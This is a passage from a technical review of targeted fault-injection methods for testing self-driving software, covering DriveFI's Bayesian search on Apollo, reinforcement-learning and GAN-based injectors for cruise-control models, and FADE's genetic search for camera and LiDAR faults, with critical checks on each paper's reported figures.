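About 95% of the hazards involved a pedestrian, and the rest were lane violations. The paper calls the pedestrian cases accidents, although a car that stopped 0.9 metres short of the pedestrian would also count as one. In the scenario whose results the paper plots, the median closest approach was 0.32 metres, compared with 11.19 metres in the golden runs.

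Whether a fault was critical depended more on when it happened than on its type. All the critical faults were in 68 of the 7,200 scenes, which is about 9 seconds out of 16 minutes of driving at 7.5 scenes a second. On average, about 8 of the 41 fault types were critical in each of these 68 scenes.

The three scenarios, which the paper labels DS4, DS5 and DS6, differed widely:

| Scenario | Critical scenes | Predicted critical faults | "Hazard rate" in the paper |
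|---|---|---|---|
| DS4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| DS5 | 0.88% (about 21) | 0.20% (about 197) | 0.36 |
| DS6 | 1.96% (about 47) | 0.36% (about 354) | 0.20 |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the paper's percentages. The fault counts add up to about 551, and rounding can explain nearly all of the difference from 561.

The last column is hard to reconcile with the 82% in the text, which is consistent with the counts of 561 predicted faults and 460 hazards. If the column gives the share of predicted faults that caused hazards, there would have been only about 142 hazards, and only a fifth of the DS6 faults would have caused one. But the median closest approach of 0.32 metres means that at least half of them did. If the rates are percentages of all possible faults, like those in the column before, DS5 would have had about 354 hazards from only 197 predicted faults. The column may be a copying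 error, because its two nonzero values are the same as those in the critical-fault column but in the opposite order.

#### The moments of vulnerability

DS4 is the Apollo scenario in which all the other traffic was in another lane. Jha and colleagues had not expected a single fault to move the ego vehicle into that lane.

DS5 was vulnerable at two kinds of moment. When the stack first registered a pedestrian, and the tracker had no earlier frames to fall back on, the search chose faults that removed the pedestrian or changed their class. When the car began to brake, the search chose faults in the planner or PID controller that made the car accelerate.

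The same moments were dangerous in DS6, and so were turns. Apollo tends to follow the vehicle ahead when lane markings disappear from its data, so missing markings could be harmless on a turn if there was a vehicle to follow. Without one, missing markings or a false steering value could take the car out of its lane.

#### The modules most often chosen

False throttle values made up 24% of the 561 predicted faults and led to collisions. False inputs to the PID controller were 18%, and false obstacle classes after sensor fusion were 15%. A false controller input can be as dangerous as a false throttle command. For example, if the controller receives a speed reading that is half the true value, it may add throttle to make up the difference.

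For lane violations, the most common targets were the lane type (2% of the 561), the throttle (1.4%) and the steering (1.4%). The search never selected about 23 of the 41 fault types (56%), including a false object class from the camera alone. This fits the earlier evidence that sensor fusion can correct an error from one sensor but cannot protect its own output from a later fault.

The order of the modules differs greatly from the ranking Jha and colleagues drew from their untargeted runs, in which steering came first among Apollo's modules and throttle fourth. That ranking counted any unusual driving, while the Bayesian search looks only for a loss of safety. The search may also favour throttle faults because it predicts only one step ahead, and these affect the car's speed immediately. The percentages describe the faults the network selected, so they do not directly measure how dangerous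 each module is.

### How far the assumptions hold

In the simulator, 82% of the faults on the list were dangerous, but this rate does not measure how many dangerous faults the network missed. The random experiments give only a rough limit on that number. The paper reports about 5,000 random experiments, of which 2,400 tested DriveAV's graphics processor, so at most 2,600 could have been single-frame faults in Apollo's module outputs. Even if all 2,600 were, and none caused a hazard, up to about 0.1% of the faults that the network rejected could still be dangerous (at 95% confidence). That would be about 340 of the almost 295,000 rejected faults, which is not far below the 460 that the search found.

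#### Prediction one step ahead

DriveFI evaluates a fault by the car's state at the next step. This is reasonable for a false throttle command that lasts one frame, but some errors take longer to have an effect. A deleted pedestrian may stay missing while the tracker builds a new track, and a false PID input may remain in the controller's accumulated term.

The Apollo results suggest that such lasting effects were important. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, and a fault replaces braking at 6 m/s² with acceleration at 3 m/s² for one step. The car ends the step 1.2 m/s faster than it should, which adds about 2 metres to its stopping distance. In DS6, however, the median closest approach fell by almost 11 metres. At 10 m/s, the car would have to delay braking for about a second, or seven to eight steps, to lose that much distance.

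The paper does not explain this difference. The one-step calculation may have identified moments when the car had little room without capturing how the hazard then developed. It may also have missed faults whose first step looked harmless.

#### Linear effects and unchanging dynamics

In a network of weighted sums, a given change in one variable has the same predicted effect in every scene. Raising the throttle by 0.4 is predicted to add as much speed at 5 m/s as at 33.5 m/s, although a real car usually accelerates less at high speed. Changing a pedestrian's class has the same predicted effect on braking whether the pedestrian is 5 metres away or 50, although a real planner may brake hard at 5 metres and not react at 50.

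The network also uses the same weights throughout the drive, and it assumes that the car's previous state and the recorded software variables determine its next state. Apollo's behaviour on turns is hard to fit into this model because losing the lane markings has little effect when there is a vehicle to follow but a large effect when there isn't, and a single weight cannot describe both cases.

If the predicted effect on speed is the same everywhere, most of the difference between scenes must come from the physics. A throttle fault is critical when the stopping distance it adds is larger than δ in the golden run. A simpler method might therefore work nearly as well. It would rank the scenes by δ, then inject maximum throttle or delete the nearest obstacle where δ is smallest. Jha and colleagues compared their search with random injection but not with such a rule, so it is unclear how much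 the Bayesian network contributed.

#### Simplified motion

Jha and colleagues left skidding, tyres, weather, sloping roads and banked curves out of the equations of motion to avoid further assumptions about the car and the road. On a wet road, the car may need more distance to stop than the model predicts, so the search could miss dangerous faults. If the car brakes harder than the model assumes, the search could flag harmless faults as dangerous, which may explain some of the 101 predicted faults that caused no hazard.

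Predictions for steering faults are especially sensitive to the assumption that the steering angle stays fixed during the stop. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, an unwanted angle of 0.1 degrees would carry a car about 2.7 metres sideways during a 94-metre stop. If the stack corrected the angle after one step, the car would move less than a centimetre sideways during that step, though its heading would also be slightly off. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how much of the false angle the network predicts will remain at the next step. Since the search selected so few steering faults, the network probably predicted that the stack would correct almost all of it.

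#### The causal graph

*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) explains that Bayesian networks and causal models both use directed graphs without loops to represent how variables depend on each other. But the arrows in a Bayesian network don't necessarily represent causes. DriveFI can use the do-operator only if the arrows in its network represent causes.

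This assumption is easier to defend for software than for something like a disease, because engineers can read in the code which module sends data to which. The random injections in the training data also support it, because they show what happened when a variable was forced to a false value.

Still, a data-flow diagram can leave out real causes. Two modules that share a processor can slow each other down without exchanging data. Other drivers may also react to the ego vehicle's mistake, but the prediction relies on a golden run in which that mistake never happened. Replaying the selected faults in the simulator can expose false alarms caused by a missing arrow in the diagram, but it can't find dangerous faults that the network failed to select.

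### Work since 2019

A survey of testing methods, *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), called Bayesian fault injection a "clever approach" but did not test it. The most direct continuation is a doctoral dissertation from the original team, Jha's *Assessing Dependability of Emergent Large-Scale Autonomous Systems in the Wild* (2021), which presents the same method and equations. Its summary reports that the injector found 5 unique bugs and 500 failure patterns, and gives a speed-up of 1,600 times instead of 3,690. The bugs are flaws already in the stack, whereas the 561 critical faults are disturbances that the injector adds. The dissertation also reports that LG, Qualcomm, Samsung and Intel took an interest in the tool, which is weaker evidence of its value than regular use.

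The team's project page, *Autonomous Vehicle Resilience*, lists several related tools. BDLFI has a similar name but uses Bayesian deep learning to model how faults spread inside a neural network. RoboTack is an attack tool the team built on the Bayesian injector. It uses a neural network to decide during the drive what to corrupt and when.

Another line of work could make the search more selective. DriveFI's d_safe depends on the nearest object in the car's path, but the nearest object is not always the one that most limits what the car can do. Jha, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Watch out for the risky actors*, instead measured how much each road user affects the car's plan. They ran the planner once with everyone present and once with road user i removed, and compared the two planned paths:

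γᵢ = |Z − Z₋ᵢ|

where Z is the planned path with all road users and Z₋ᵢ is the path without road user i. A large γᵢ means that this road user strongly affects where the car can go.

A test of the measure used one simulated scenario with the ego vehicle and six others. Near the end, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. That vehicle still scored much lower than two others, whose median scores were 6 and 4, because the ego vehicle had already decided to change lanes. This example shows that the measure can pick out a vehicle that matters to the ego vehicle's plan even if it is not directly ahead.

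The test was limited because the stack received perfect information about the other vehicles and the scenario included no injected faults. The planner also used random sampling, so two planned paths could differ by chance even if the removed vehicle was irrelevant.

The dissertation applies the idea to fault injection. In a set of real driving data, Jha found that fewer than 0.1% of the surrounding road users constrained the ego vehicle. An injector could therefore skip faults that affect only the other road users, and the dissertation reports that this made assessment up to 24 times faster than existing methods. This approach reduces the number of objects to corrupt at each moment, whereas the Bayesian search first looks for dangerous moments.

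*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) injected faults into a newer version of Apollo, 7.0, in five collision scenarios taken from US crash reports on self-driving cars. It corrupted each module's output messages to cause a collision, then tested whether its tool could identify the module responsible. The experiment shows that false module outputs can cause collisions in this version too. But the researchers created these faults to produce crashes for diagnosis, so the study does not test whether DriveFI's network would have found them.

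Later targeted injectors select faults in other ways. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* describes a search for critical locations in the neural networks of openpilot and of Learning by Cheating, a research agent. The search ranks locations with a modified Taylor criterion, which estimates how much a small change at each one would affect the output. Zhao and colleagues search for harmful bit flips in a driving network and use safety rules to decide when during a drive to activate them.

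None of these studies reran the Bayesian search on a newer stack, so the only evidence for the 82% success rate is a single campaign with Apollo 3.0, run by the team that developed the method. All of the campaign's confirmed hazards came from two urban drives.

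## Can a fault injector learn from its own trials?

DriveFI learns from recorded drives before its search begins, but it does not use the results of its simulated tests to choose later faults. An injector can instead use the outcome of each trial to choose the next fault. Most work on this idea uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score, or reward. Here the action is a fault, and the reward rises as the car gets closer to breaking a safety rule.

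Most of the experiments use small simulation models of driver-assistance functions such as adaptive cruise control. These models are far simpler than Apollo or DriveAV and take seconds to simulate, so researchers can run thousands of trials.

### One training episode

In *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection* (2020), Moradi, Oakes and colleagues used a cruise-control model from MathWorks, the maker of the simulation software Simulink. The controller holds the speed set by the driver and slows the ego vehicle if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a safe distance. In the simulated drive, a vehicle from another lane cuts in front of the ego vehicle and later moves back.

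The researchers fixed the fault's location and type. From some moment on, the velocity sensor reports a constant false value. The agent chooses the value and the moment, and it observes the ego vehicle's acceleration and the gap ahead. One simulated drive is an episode. For illustration, suppose the car travels at 25 m/s and the agent picks a false reading of 15 m/s from the eighth second:

1. For eight seconds the controller receives the true speed, and the car drives normally.
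2. The reading drops to 15 m/s. The controller accelerates to get back to the set speed, so the true speed climbs above 25 m/s.
3. The other vehicle cuts in. The controller misjudges how fast the gap is closing and brakes too little or too late.
4. The gap shrinks and the reward rises.
5. The agent uses the record of observations, actions and rewards to adjust its choices, and the next episode starts.

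The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains two neural networks. The actor turns observations into a fault, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a), for action a in situation s, towards

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the actor's choice there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The actor then shifts its output in the direction that the critic predicts will earn more. Random noise in the actions keeps the agent trying new faults.

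Moradi and colleagues wrote the reward by hand. It simplifies to

R = 100/x² + 0.1v − t

where x is the gap in metres (capped at 200), v is the ego vehicle's speed and t is the time. The gap term is worth 100 at 1 metre but only 0.25 at 20 metres. At longer range, the agent therefore gains more by making the car go faster than by closing the gap, and the extra speed helps bring about the close approach. This fits the researchers' finding that the agent found fewer critical faults without the speed term. They included the time term to encourage early faults, but time passes at the same rate whatever the agent does. The term can affect the choice of fault only if a crash ends the episode early.

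### Turning a safety rule into a reward

Engineers can also derive the reward from a formal safety rule. Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about how signals behave over time. For example, the rule that the gap d must not fall below the safe distance d_safe during the first 30 seconds is

G[0,30] (d − d_safe ≥ 0)

where G means "always". A drive either satisfies this rule or breaks it, but a yes-or-no reward would teach the agent very little. Nearly all early trials would get the same answer, and the agent could not distinguish a near miss from a fault with no effect.

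The logic therefore also has a numerical measure called robustness. For an "always" rule, it is the smallest margin at any moment:

ρ = min (d(t) − d_safe), for t from 0 to 30 seconds

Suppose the safe distance is 30 metres and the gap shrinks from 45 metres to 26 before widening again. Then ρ is −4, and the reward, −ρ, is 4. A drive with a smallest gap of 31 metres gets a reward of −1, and one with a smallest gap of 40 metres gets −10. Neither of these two drives breaks the rule, but their rewards differ, so the agent can learn which fault came closer to breaking it.

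*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already used robustness to guide learning agents. Falsification is a search for a case in which a system breaks its specification. *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023) explains that falsification mainly varies the system's inputs, while fault injection also assumes a fault inside the system.

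#### How a reward can mislead

Agents normally maximise the sum of their rewards over an episode, so they can prefer the wrong fault. Suppose the reward each second is d_safe − d. A fault that keeps the car 5 metres outside the safe distance for 30 seconds scores −150. Another fault leaves a margin of 40 metres for 29 seconds, then causes a 2-metre violation in the last second, and scores −1,158. The agent would prefer the first fault, even though only the second violates the safe distance. Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so it ranks the second fault as more dangerous.

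Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, trained an injector that lowered the vehicles' combined reward without causing more collisions. In their simulation, four connected vehicles merge at a motorway on-ramp. Which vehicle misperceives which neighbour is random, and a DDPG agent chooses the errors in position and speed, within a limit. The agent's reward is the negative of the vehicles' combined reward, which falls when they collide but also when they take longer to merge.

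Against one driving policy, the trained injector lowered the vehicles' average reward from −1.26 under random faults to −4.91. However, the collision rate also fell, from 21.2% to 18.4%, while the merge took about one time step longer. In one example, the injector made a vehicle ahead appear closer and slower than it was. The vehicle behind it braked, and then two others did. Of the three policies that Shi and colleagues tested this way, only one had a higher collision rate under learned faults than under random ones, at 13.3% compared with 12.9%.

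Agents can also find failures that are of little use to engineers. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a failure without internal knowledge of the system. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that this method tends to find failures the car could not have avoided and to repeat the same types. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures.

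Stress testing accounts for how likely a disturbance is. *How Do We Fail?* (2022), which applies it to perception systems, searches for the most probable disturbances that cause a failure. The cruise-control reward has no term for likelihood, so the agent gets no extra reward for choosing a plausible fault over an implausible one.

### The first cruise-control results

Moradi and colleagues compared their agent with random injection, which drew the false value and its start time from uniform distributions:

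| | Random injection (average of two runs) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations until the first critical fault | 15 | 3 |
| Critical faults in 100 simulations | 3 | 19 |

The difference in the first row could easily be luck. If 3% of random faults are critical, a random search has about a 9% chance of finding one within three simulations. An agent also can't have learned much from only two episodes.

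The difference between 19 and 3 is too large to be due to chance alone, but the 19 faults may be very similar. The researchers observed that the agent often repeated the same fault values, as one would expect once it had found a rewarding fault. The agent therefore found fewer separate weaknesses than critical episodes.

The test for a critical fault was also loose. Moradi and colleagues treated an episode as unsafe if its reward exceeded that of the fault-free drive. Since the reward includes speed, a fault that only made the car faster might count as critical. They did check one example. They took the value and time the agent chose most often in one unsafe episode and injected them as a fixed fault. The gap stayed below the safe distance from about the 12th to the 20th second.

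The comparison leaves out the time the researchers spent designing and redesigning the agent, which they describe as trial and error. They found that sudden jumps in the reward made the search much slower, and they recommend checking the reward on ordinary simulations before training. Reinforcement learning usually aims to settle on a single best choice, but the researchers did not want the agent to settle on a single best fault because it would then stop exploring.

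### Five algorithms and three rewards

Moradi, Van Acker and Denil (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They tested cruise-control and automatic emergency braking models, again from MathWorks. The agent could now change the fault at every simulation step, so it could build up a pattern over the whole drive. It replaced the velocity signal with false values in the cruise-control model and added noise to a signal in the emergency braking model.

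The researchers trained five algorithms: DDPG and four others of the same actor-critic family, known as TD3, SAC, PPO and A2C. They combined each with three rewards:

- **Specification:** the safe distance minus the actual gap.
- **Temporal logic:** the negative of robustness, −ρ.
- **Custom:** −10 × gap + speed − time.

They ran all 15 combinations once with default settings and again after tuning, an automatic search for better settings. Each agent trained for 100 episodes. They compared the untuned agents with about 70,000 runs of random injection, and the tuned agents with about 450,000.

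| Method | Cruise control: faults found | Cruise control: highest severity | Emergency braking: faults found | Emergency braking: highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned agents (about 6 hours) | 10 | 118.5 | 1 | 1.34 |
| About 70,000 random runs | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| Tuned agents (115 and 156 hours) | 10 | 136.1 | 6 | 1.34 |
| About 450,000 random runs | 1 | 8.28 | 3 | 1.92 |

#### What counts as one fault

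A fault means something different in each kind of search. In the random search, it is one simulation that broke the safety rule, while in the learning-based search it seems to be one trained agent whose fault pattern broke the rule. The learning procedure trains an agent, injects the critical fault it has learned and saves the outcome, and the researchers ran each experiment three times. If so, ten faults would mean that 10 of 45 trained agents succeeded.

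This way of counting could favour either side. An agent that caused violations in dozens of training episodes would count only once, while two agents that learned nearly the same pattern would count twice. In emergency braking, all the faults the agents found had the same severity, so several may be the same failure.

#### Whether the time was equal

Moradi, Van Acker and Denil state that both methods received about the same computing time, but their figures for the larger comparison do not fit this. At the smaller campaign's speed of 70,000 random runs in six hours, 450,000 random runs would have taken about 39 hours, while the tuned agents used 115 hours for cruise control and 156 for emergency braking. Equal time would have allowed roughly 1.4 million random runs for cruise control and 1.8 million for emergency braking.

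If those runs had used random injection, they would have found about 3 faults in cruise control and 12 in emergency braking at the rates it achieved, while the tuned agents found 10 and 6. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only one and three observed faults, but they leave the advantage in emergency braking in doubt. The untuned cruise-control result is much stronger, with ten faults against none in about the same time.

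#### A weak form of random injection

Random injection also drew a new value at every step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a 30-second drive has 300 draws, so high and low values mostly cancel out. If the values range from −1 to 1, their average is usually within a few hundredths of zero. A learning agent can instead hold an extreme value for any number of steps.

The 2020 study made random injection more likely to cause a critical failure by holding one random value until the end of the drive, and about 3% of those faults were critical. The models differ, so the rates are not directly comparable, but holding a random value would probably have made random injection a much stronger baseline in 2023 as well.

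#### When random injection found the worse fault

In emergency braking, random injection found the most severe fault, at 1.92 against 1.34 for reinforcement learning. Moradi, Van Acker and Denil call the difference negligible, although 1.92 is 43% higher. This result weakens their conclusion that reinforcement learning generally found more severe faults, especially since they say their agents look for severe faults rather than many faults.

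The very high severities in cruise control are hard to interpret. Severity is −ρ, the number of metres by which the gap fell short of the safe distance. The safe distance was at most 50 metres, so a severity of 118.5 would put the ego vehicle at least 68 metres past the vehicle it was following. The simulation apparently let one car drive through the other, so a higher severity beyond the point of collision does not mean a worse crash.

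#### Which settings worked

The injector found 11 of the 20 cruise-control faults with the custom reward, 6 with the temporal-logic reward and 3 with the specification reward. Of the 7 emergency-braking faults, it found 3 with the temporal-logic reward and 2 with each of the others. The temporal-logic reward therefore gave usable results without hand-chosen weights, but with so few faults the ranking could easily change.

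No algorithm was consistently the best. Tuning reduced the number of faults A2C found from four to one in cruise control but raised it from one to four in emergency braking. For cruise control as a whole, tuning took about 20 times as long and found no additional faults.

The default discount factor γ was 0.99 for every algorithm. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a reward that arrives 10 seconds later keeps 37% of its weight, and one that arrives 30 seconds later keeps 5%. The agents therefore had more difficulty learning from faults with a delayed effect, though some still managed it. In the plotted example, the car kept accelerating and reached the safe distance only after about 30 seconds.

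### Generating faults instead of rewarding them

*DELFASE* (Sedaghatbaf, Moradi and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative adversarial network instead of a reward function. Such a network is a pair of neural networks, best known for producing realistic images. Normally, a discriminator learns to distinguish real examples from fakes produced by a generator, while the generator learns to produce fakes that the discriminator classifies as real. In DELFASE, critical faults replace the real examples and harmless faults replace the fakes. The discriminator learns to predict whether a fault is critical, and the generator learns to produce faults that the discriminator classifies as critical.

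The test system was a cruise-control model in which the injector adds an offset to the acceleration command. Each fault has three parameters, the size of the offset, its start time and its duration, and each parameter lies between 0 and 7. A fault is critical if the gap falls below 4 metres, the length of a car in the simulation. DELFASE repeats five steps:

1. The generator turns random numbers into 128 faults.
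2. The injector tests each fault in the simulator.
3. The tool labels each fault critical or harmless.
4. It selects 32 of the labelled faults for training.
5. It trains the discriminator on them, then holds the discriminator fixed and trains the generator against it.

In passive mode, the tool selects the 32 training faults at random. In active mode, it prioritizes faults that differ from those already in the training data and for which the discriminator's prediction is uncertain. It gives more weight to difference early on and to uncertainty later.

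Sedaghatbaf and colleagues ran 100 iterations of each mode and injected the same number of uniformly random faults:

| | Random | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical among the first 1,280 faults | 135 | 0 | 386 |
| Critical among the first 2,560 faults | 254 | 590 | 1,440 |
| Critical among all 12,800 faults | 1,305 (10%) | 10,328 (81%) | 11,425 (89%) |
| Total time | 8.6 hours | 7.7 hours | 7.6 hours |

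Passive mode did worse than random injection at first, because its untrained generator produced no critical faults in ten iterations. Active mode was ahead from the first recorded point. Training added only about a second per iteration, and both modes finished sooner than random injection because the simulator stops as soon as a fault proves critical.

The percentages that the paper calls "fault coverage" are the share of injected faults that were critical, not the share of the dangerous part of the fault space that DELFASE found. A generator that produced thousands of slight variations on one large, long-lasting offset would also score close to 100%. Generative adversarial networks are well known for collapsing onto a few similar outputs in this way. Active mode favours variety in the training data, but nothing forces the generator to keep producing varied faults. The 1,305 critical faults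 from random injection are spread evenly over the dangerous region, so they may give engineers a better map of it.

The problem was also fairly easy. Sedaghatbaf and colleagues chose 7 as the upper limit after testing 100 faults with at least two parameters above it and finding that 87 were critical. Faults clearly become more dangerous towards the upper end of the range, so a simple rule such as "try large, long offsets first" might have done well, but they did not test one. Both reinforcement-learning studies likewise compared their agents only with random injection, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a neural network.

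### What engineers must know in advance

A Bayesian search needs a causal model of the stack, while these methods treat the system as a box with a few accessible signals. They still need a good deal of information:

| Method | What engineers supply | When the simulator runs |
|---|---|---|
| DriveFI | The connections between modules, equations of motion, and logs of normal and faulty drives | To produce the logs and confirm the selected faults |
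| Reinforcement learning | The fault's location, type and range, signals to observe, and a reward | For every trial |
| DELFASE | The fault's location and type, parameter ranges, and a pass-or-fail safety check | For every trial |

In the cruise-control and emergency-braking experiments, people had already chosen where to inject the fault. Jha and colleagues let their search choose among 41 fault types in several modules. The 2023 reinforcement-learning method can take a list of locations, but it handles them one at a time and trains separately for each. Moradi, Van Acker and Denil also warn that engineers cannot reuse an agent trained on one system for another.

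Mistakes in the supplied information also matter, because an agent searches whatever range it receives, even an unrealistic one. The 2023 paper lists a range of −3 to 2 for the false velocity, which matches the car's acceleration limits in m/s² rather than its speed range of 0 to 30 m/s.

In return, the reward or label comes from the simulated drive itself, so it can reflect slow-building effects that DriveFI's one-step prediction might miss.

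The drawback of learning from trials is that it takes many simulations. A harmless run of the DELFASE model takes about 2.4 seconds, but an Apollo drive in the DriveFI study took about nine minutes. At nine minutes each, DELFASE's 12,800 trials would take 80 days on one simulator, and 100 training episodes for a single agent would take 15 hours. DriveFI evaluated 295,200 faults in under four hours because it did not simulate each one.

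### Work in 2025 and 2026

This demand on resources may help explain why reinforcement-learning fault injection seems to have stayed with small models. Shi and colleagues attacked learned merging policies in a simplified traffic simulator, with no cameras, LiDAR or perception software. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) still only proposes using reinforcement learning to inject faults in automotive chips. The agent would look for gaps in fault detection rather than for collisions. It would pick each fault based on current diagnostic coverage, a measure of how well the chip's safety mechanisms detect faults, and its reward would be the gain in coverage relative to the resources the injection used.

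Researchers have used feedback from trials in other ways on full stacks. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used it to guide a search for dangerous sensor faults in Apollo. *MARL-OT* (2025) does use reinforcement learning to find safety violations in driving systems, but it is closer to scenario search than to fault injection.

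Language models can also reduce the manual work. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) uses them to generate fault tests from written safety requirements, then tries the tests on real-time models of a petrol engine and a vehicle. Because the method takes its starting point from the requirements, it does not need a long series of trials to find one.

With Yuan and Kurdahi's FaultGene, engineers provide a traffic scenario and specify the fault's type, timing and severity, and a language model writes a test program. During development, the researchers ran the programs on a driving stack on real embedded hardware. They returned those that failed to run, changed the scenario or showed no effect from the fault, sometimes with feedback to change the timing or make the fault more severe. They then trained the model on 600 corrected examples.

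On 200 new combinations for each type of stack, 96% of the programs for the layered stack compiled, up from 68%, and 93% of those that compiled ran to completion, up from 81%. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparing tests for one type of fault takes 10 minutes instead of 12 hours. Over a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types, this would cut the total from 440 hours to 203. The total would fall by only about half because the drives take as long as before.

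FaultGene therefore learns from trials how to write a working test for a fault that engineers have already chosen. The corrections removed tests in which the fault had no effect, which could have made the self-driving stack look more fragile than it is. The dropped-frame tests show little sign of this, since the share of completed drives stayed within 8 percentage points of the share in hand-written tests.

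## How are dangerous camera, LiDAR and perception faults found?

The learning-based injectors mostly worked on small models without cameras or LiDAR. Each test of a sensor fault in a full driving stack requires a 3D simulation, and even a simple fault such as a dirty lens has several properties that can vary at once. Tian and colleagues built FADE, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for camera and LiDAR faults that make Apollo unsafe.

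Two other recent studies test fixed lists of faults instead of searching for them. One corrupts the sensors that Autoware uses to detect obstacles and locate itself. The other falsifies the information about nearby vehicles that perception passes to the rest of the stack, regardless of what might cause such an error.

### The faults that FADE injects

FADE has 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of LiDAR fault:

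| Sensor | Damage or wear | Interference from the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Tilt, displacement, dirt inside the body, broken lens, change in lens brightness, blur, colour noise | Covered lens, mud, dust, raindrops, snow, mist, ice, overexposure, white balance shift |
| LiDAR | Tilt, displacement, lost laser beams, noise from faulty circuits | Electromagnetic interference, crosstalk from other cars' LiDARs, dirt or rain on the surface, strong light |

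The last column uses "fault" in the loose sense that also covers bad weather.

Two sensors rarely fail independently at the same moment, so FADE injects one fault at a time unless the faults share a cause. For example, a strong light can overexpose the camera and swamp the LiDAR's detectors. A bumpy road can knock both sensors out of position, and sleet can settle on both.

#### Raindrops on the lens

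Each fault type is a formula with adjustable parameters. For raindrops, the formula changes the brightness of each pixel from I_e to

I_r = (1 − L) × I_e + L × [t × I_e + (1 − t) × N]

Here L is 1 where a streak of rain covers the pixel and 0 elsewhere, t is the streak's transparency, and N is random noise that represents the distortion from refracted light. Suppose a streak with a transparency of 0.6 covers a pixel with a brightness of 180 on a scale from 0 to 255. If N is 20, the new brightness is 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 20 = 116.

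The streaks' transparency, length and angle come from ranges with adjustable limits, and the number of streaks and the noise strength can also vary. A few short, transparent streaks barely change the picture, while many long, opaque ones could hide a pedestrian.

In this simplified model, the noise averages zero, so streaks darken the image on average, and they don't bend the view behind them as real drops do. The printed formula for L sums the streaks, so a pixel under two of them would get L = 2. In the example above, that pixel's brightness would drop to 52, unless the software limits L to 1.

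The formula for LiDAR tilt rotates the whole point cloud. A forward tilt of two degrees moves a point 50 metres ahead up or down by about 1.7 metres, which is enough to raise part of the road to the height of a car or sink a parked car below the road surface.

### How the genetic search works

For each fault type, FADE generates 100 traffic scenarios on highways, urban streets and intersections, drawing on data from real driving. The other road users must start within range of the ego vehicle's sensors and share a stretch of road with it, so that a sensor fault has something to affect. FADE then searches each scenario separately:

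1. Apollo drives the scenario without a fault. If it breaks a safety rule, FADE does not use the scenario.
2. FADE creates four versions of the fault with random parameters.
3. It runs the scenario with each version and gives the version two scores, one for added collision risk and one for deviation from the fault-free path.
4. It selects the best versions from the current and previous generations as parents. A version ranks among the best if no other does better on one score and at least as well on the other.
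5. It combines and alters the parents to produce new versions.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the best four versions stay the same for three generations.

In the language of genetic algorithms, each version of a fault is a chromosome, and each of its parameters is a gene. Crossover builds a new chromosome by taking each gene at random from one of two parents. Mutation then adds a small random amount to one gene. With illustrative numbers for raindrops, this might give:

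| | Number of streaks | Length | Angle | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 200 | 20 pixels | 10° | 0.8 |
| Parent B | 600 | 40 pixels | 25° | 0.5 |
| After crossover | 600 | 20 pixels | 25° | 0.5 |
| After mutation | 600 | 20 pixels | 25° | 0.4 |

Tian and colleagues set crossover to happen about 60% of the time and mutation about 70%. Faults that share a cause have two chromosomes, one for each sensor. Crossover swaps whole chromosomes, so a new version might combine one parent's camera overexposure with the other's LiDAR interference.

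#### The two objectives

The first objective uses the time to collision, an estimate of how soon two road users would collide if they carried on as they were. If the ego vehicle is 20 metres behind another car and closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds. FADE takes the shortest such time in the whole drive, T, and calculates the added risk as

I = T without the fault − T with the fault

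If the shortest time falls from 4 seconds to 1.5, the score is 2.5. Each search stays within one scenario, so the first term is the same for every version of the fault and does not affect their ranking. The printed formula for T also adds the relative speed divided by the relative acceleration. This is not the usual correction for acceleration, and it is undefined when both vehicles accelerate equally, so the software must handle that case separately.

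The second objective is the total distance between the car's positions with and without the fault, added up over all time steps:

L = Σ √((x_f − x_o)² + (y_f − y_o)²)

where (x_f, y_f) is the position with the fault and (x_o, y_o) the position without it at the same moment. (This L has nothing to do with the raindrop mask.) It can reveal that a fault is affecting the car even when no other road user is close enough to change the time to collision.

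However, a large deviation is not always dangerous. If a fault stops a car that would otherwise have continued at 10 m/s, the car is 200 metres from its fault-free position after 20 seconds. A swerve into the next lane moves the car only about 3.5 metres. The second objective therefore favours faults that make the car stop, even if it stops safely.

### Why each scenario runs with and without the fault

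Apollo might crash in the same traffic without a fault, so a crash after a fault is injected does not show that the fault caused it. Tian and colleagues criticise earlier camera-fault experiments by Secci and Ceccarelli for not checking whether the crashes would have happened anyway. FADE attributes a safety violation to the fault only if Apollo breaks no safety rules when the same scenario is run without the fault. DriveFI's definition of a critical fault has a similar condition.

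FADE counts four kinds of violation:

- The car collides with something.
- It blocks or interrupts another road user.
- It exceeds the speed limit or runs a red light.
- It fails to reach the destination that it reached without the fault.

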